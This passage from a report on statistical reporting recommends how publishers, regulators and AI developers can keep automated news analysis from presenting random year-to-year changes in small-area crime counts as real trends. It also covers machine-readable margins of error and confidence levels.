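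Editors may also object, often correctly, that they will have no story left about the year-on-year change in a small town, but they can report on a larger area. If the risk rises by 10% in each of 200 towns with an expected count of 12 burglaries, the total should go from 2,400 to 2,640, with a z of 3.4. In a single town, the same rise has an expected z of only 0.2. One county story with a table of local counts would therefore be better supported than 200 stories about local rises and falls.

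### Who could enforce the requirements

| Requirement | Who could enforce it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the figures outside the model | Publisher | Block any claim of change that has no test result |
| Give the count with the percentage | Publisher | Check the text automatically |
| Show several years | Data producer, publisher | Release a consistent series, and include it in every story |
| State the uncertainty of a change or rank | Data producer, publisher | Release margins for changes and intervals for ranks, and print them |
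| Correct for the areas searched | Publisher | Log every area and measure the software examined |
| Offer no cause without evidence | Publisher | Require an editor to approve each causal claim |
| Allow "no clear change" | Publisher, model developer | Set no quota for trends, and test models on null data |
| Keep a record | Publisher | Make it a condition of any contract with a software supplier |

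Most of these tasks fall to the publisher because only the publisher controls the whole process, from choosing the data to publishing the story. The BBC already tells its staff to sense-check automated analysis and to understand an AI tool's error rates before using it for complex data. Outside pressure is weaker. The Office for Statistics Regulation can publicly challenge a public body that uses official figures misleadingly. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes an arrangement for BBC online material under which it could give only a non-binding opinion on whether the BBC had followed its own guidelines. Ofcom has drafted a code for that material.

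When someone pastes a table into a chatbot, no publisher is involved, so the developer has the most influence. The developer could train the model to ask for margins of error or run a statistical test, and could publish the model's false-trend and detection rates. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI regulation needs statistics* (2026) recommends that UK regulators be able to require firms to produce evidence of how high-risk AI systems perform. Its case studies cover health, education and finance, and a report on burglaries may not count as high-risk. It also proposes testing whether a new version of a model matches the old one before the new one goes live, which would suit a newsroom of any size.

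### Margins of error that software can read

A program can test a change in a survey estimate only if it has the margin of error. Each of the American Community Survey's 11 billion yearly data points has a margin, according to OpenNews, and programs can download the margins along with the estimates. Under the UK's Code, producers should support reuse through "common data standards," but the Code doesn't specify a format for uncertainty.

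The file also has to state the confidence level. If a program treats the Census Bureau's 90% margins as 95% ones, a test meant to have a 5% false-positive rate will have a 10% rate. The file should also identify estimates that share data, breaks in the series and figures the producer expects to revise. Each published change could have a label recording whether it was significant, so that a program wouldn't drop the warning as it might a footnote.

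Police counts need a different approach because they have no sampling error and usually come without a margin of error. A statistical office could use many years of data from many towns to estimate how much more burglary counts vary than they would under a Poisson distribution, then publish that estimate with the counts so that software could adjust its threshold. A newsroom with five years of figures for its own town could not estimate it reliably.
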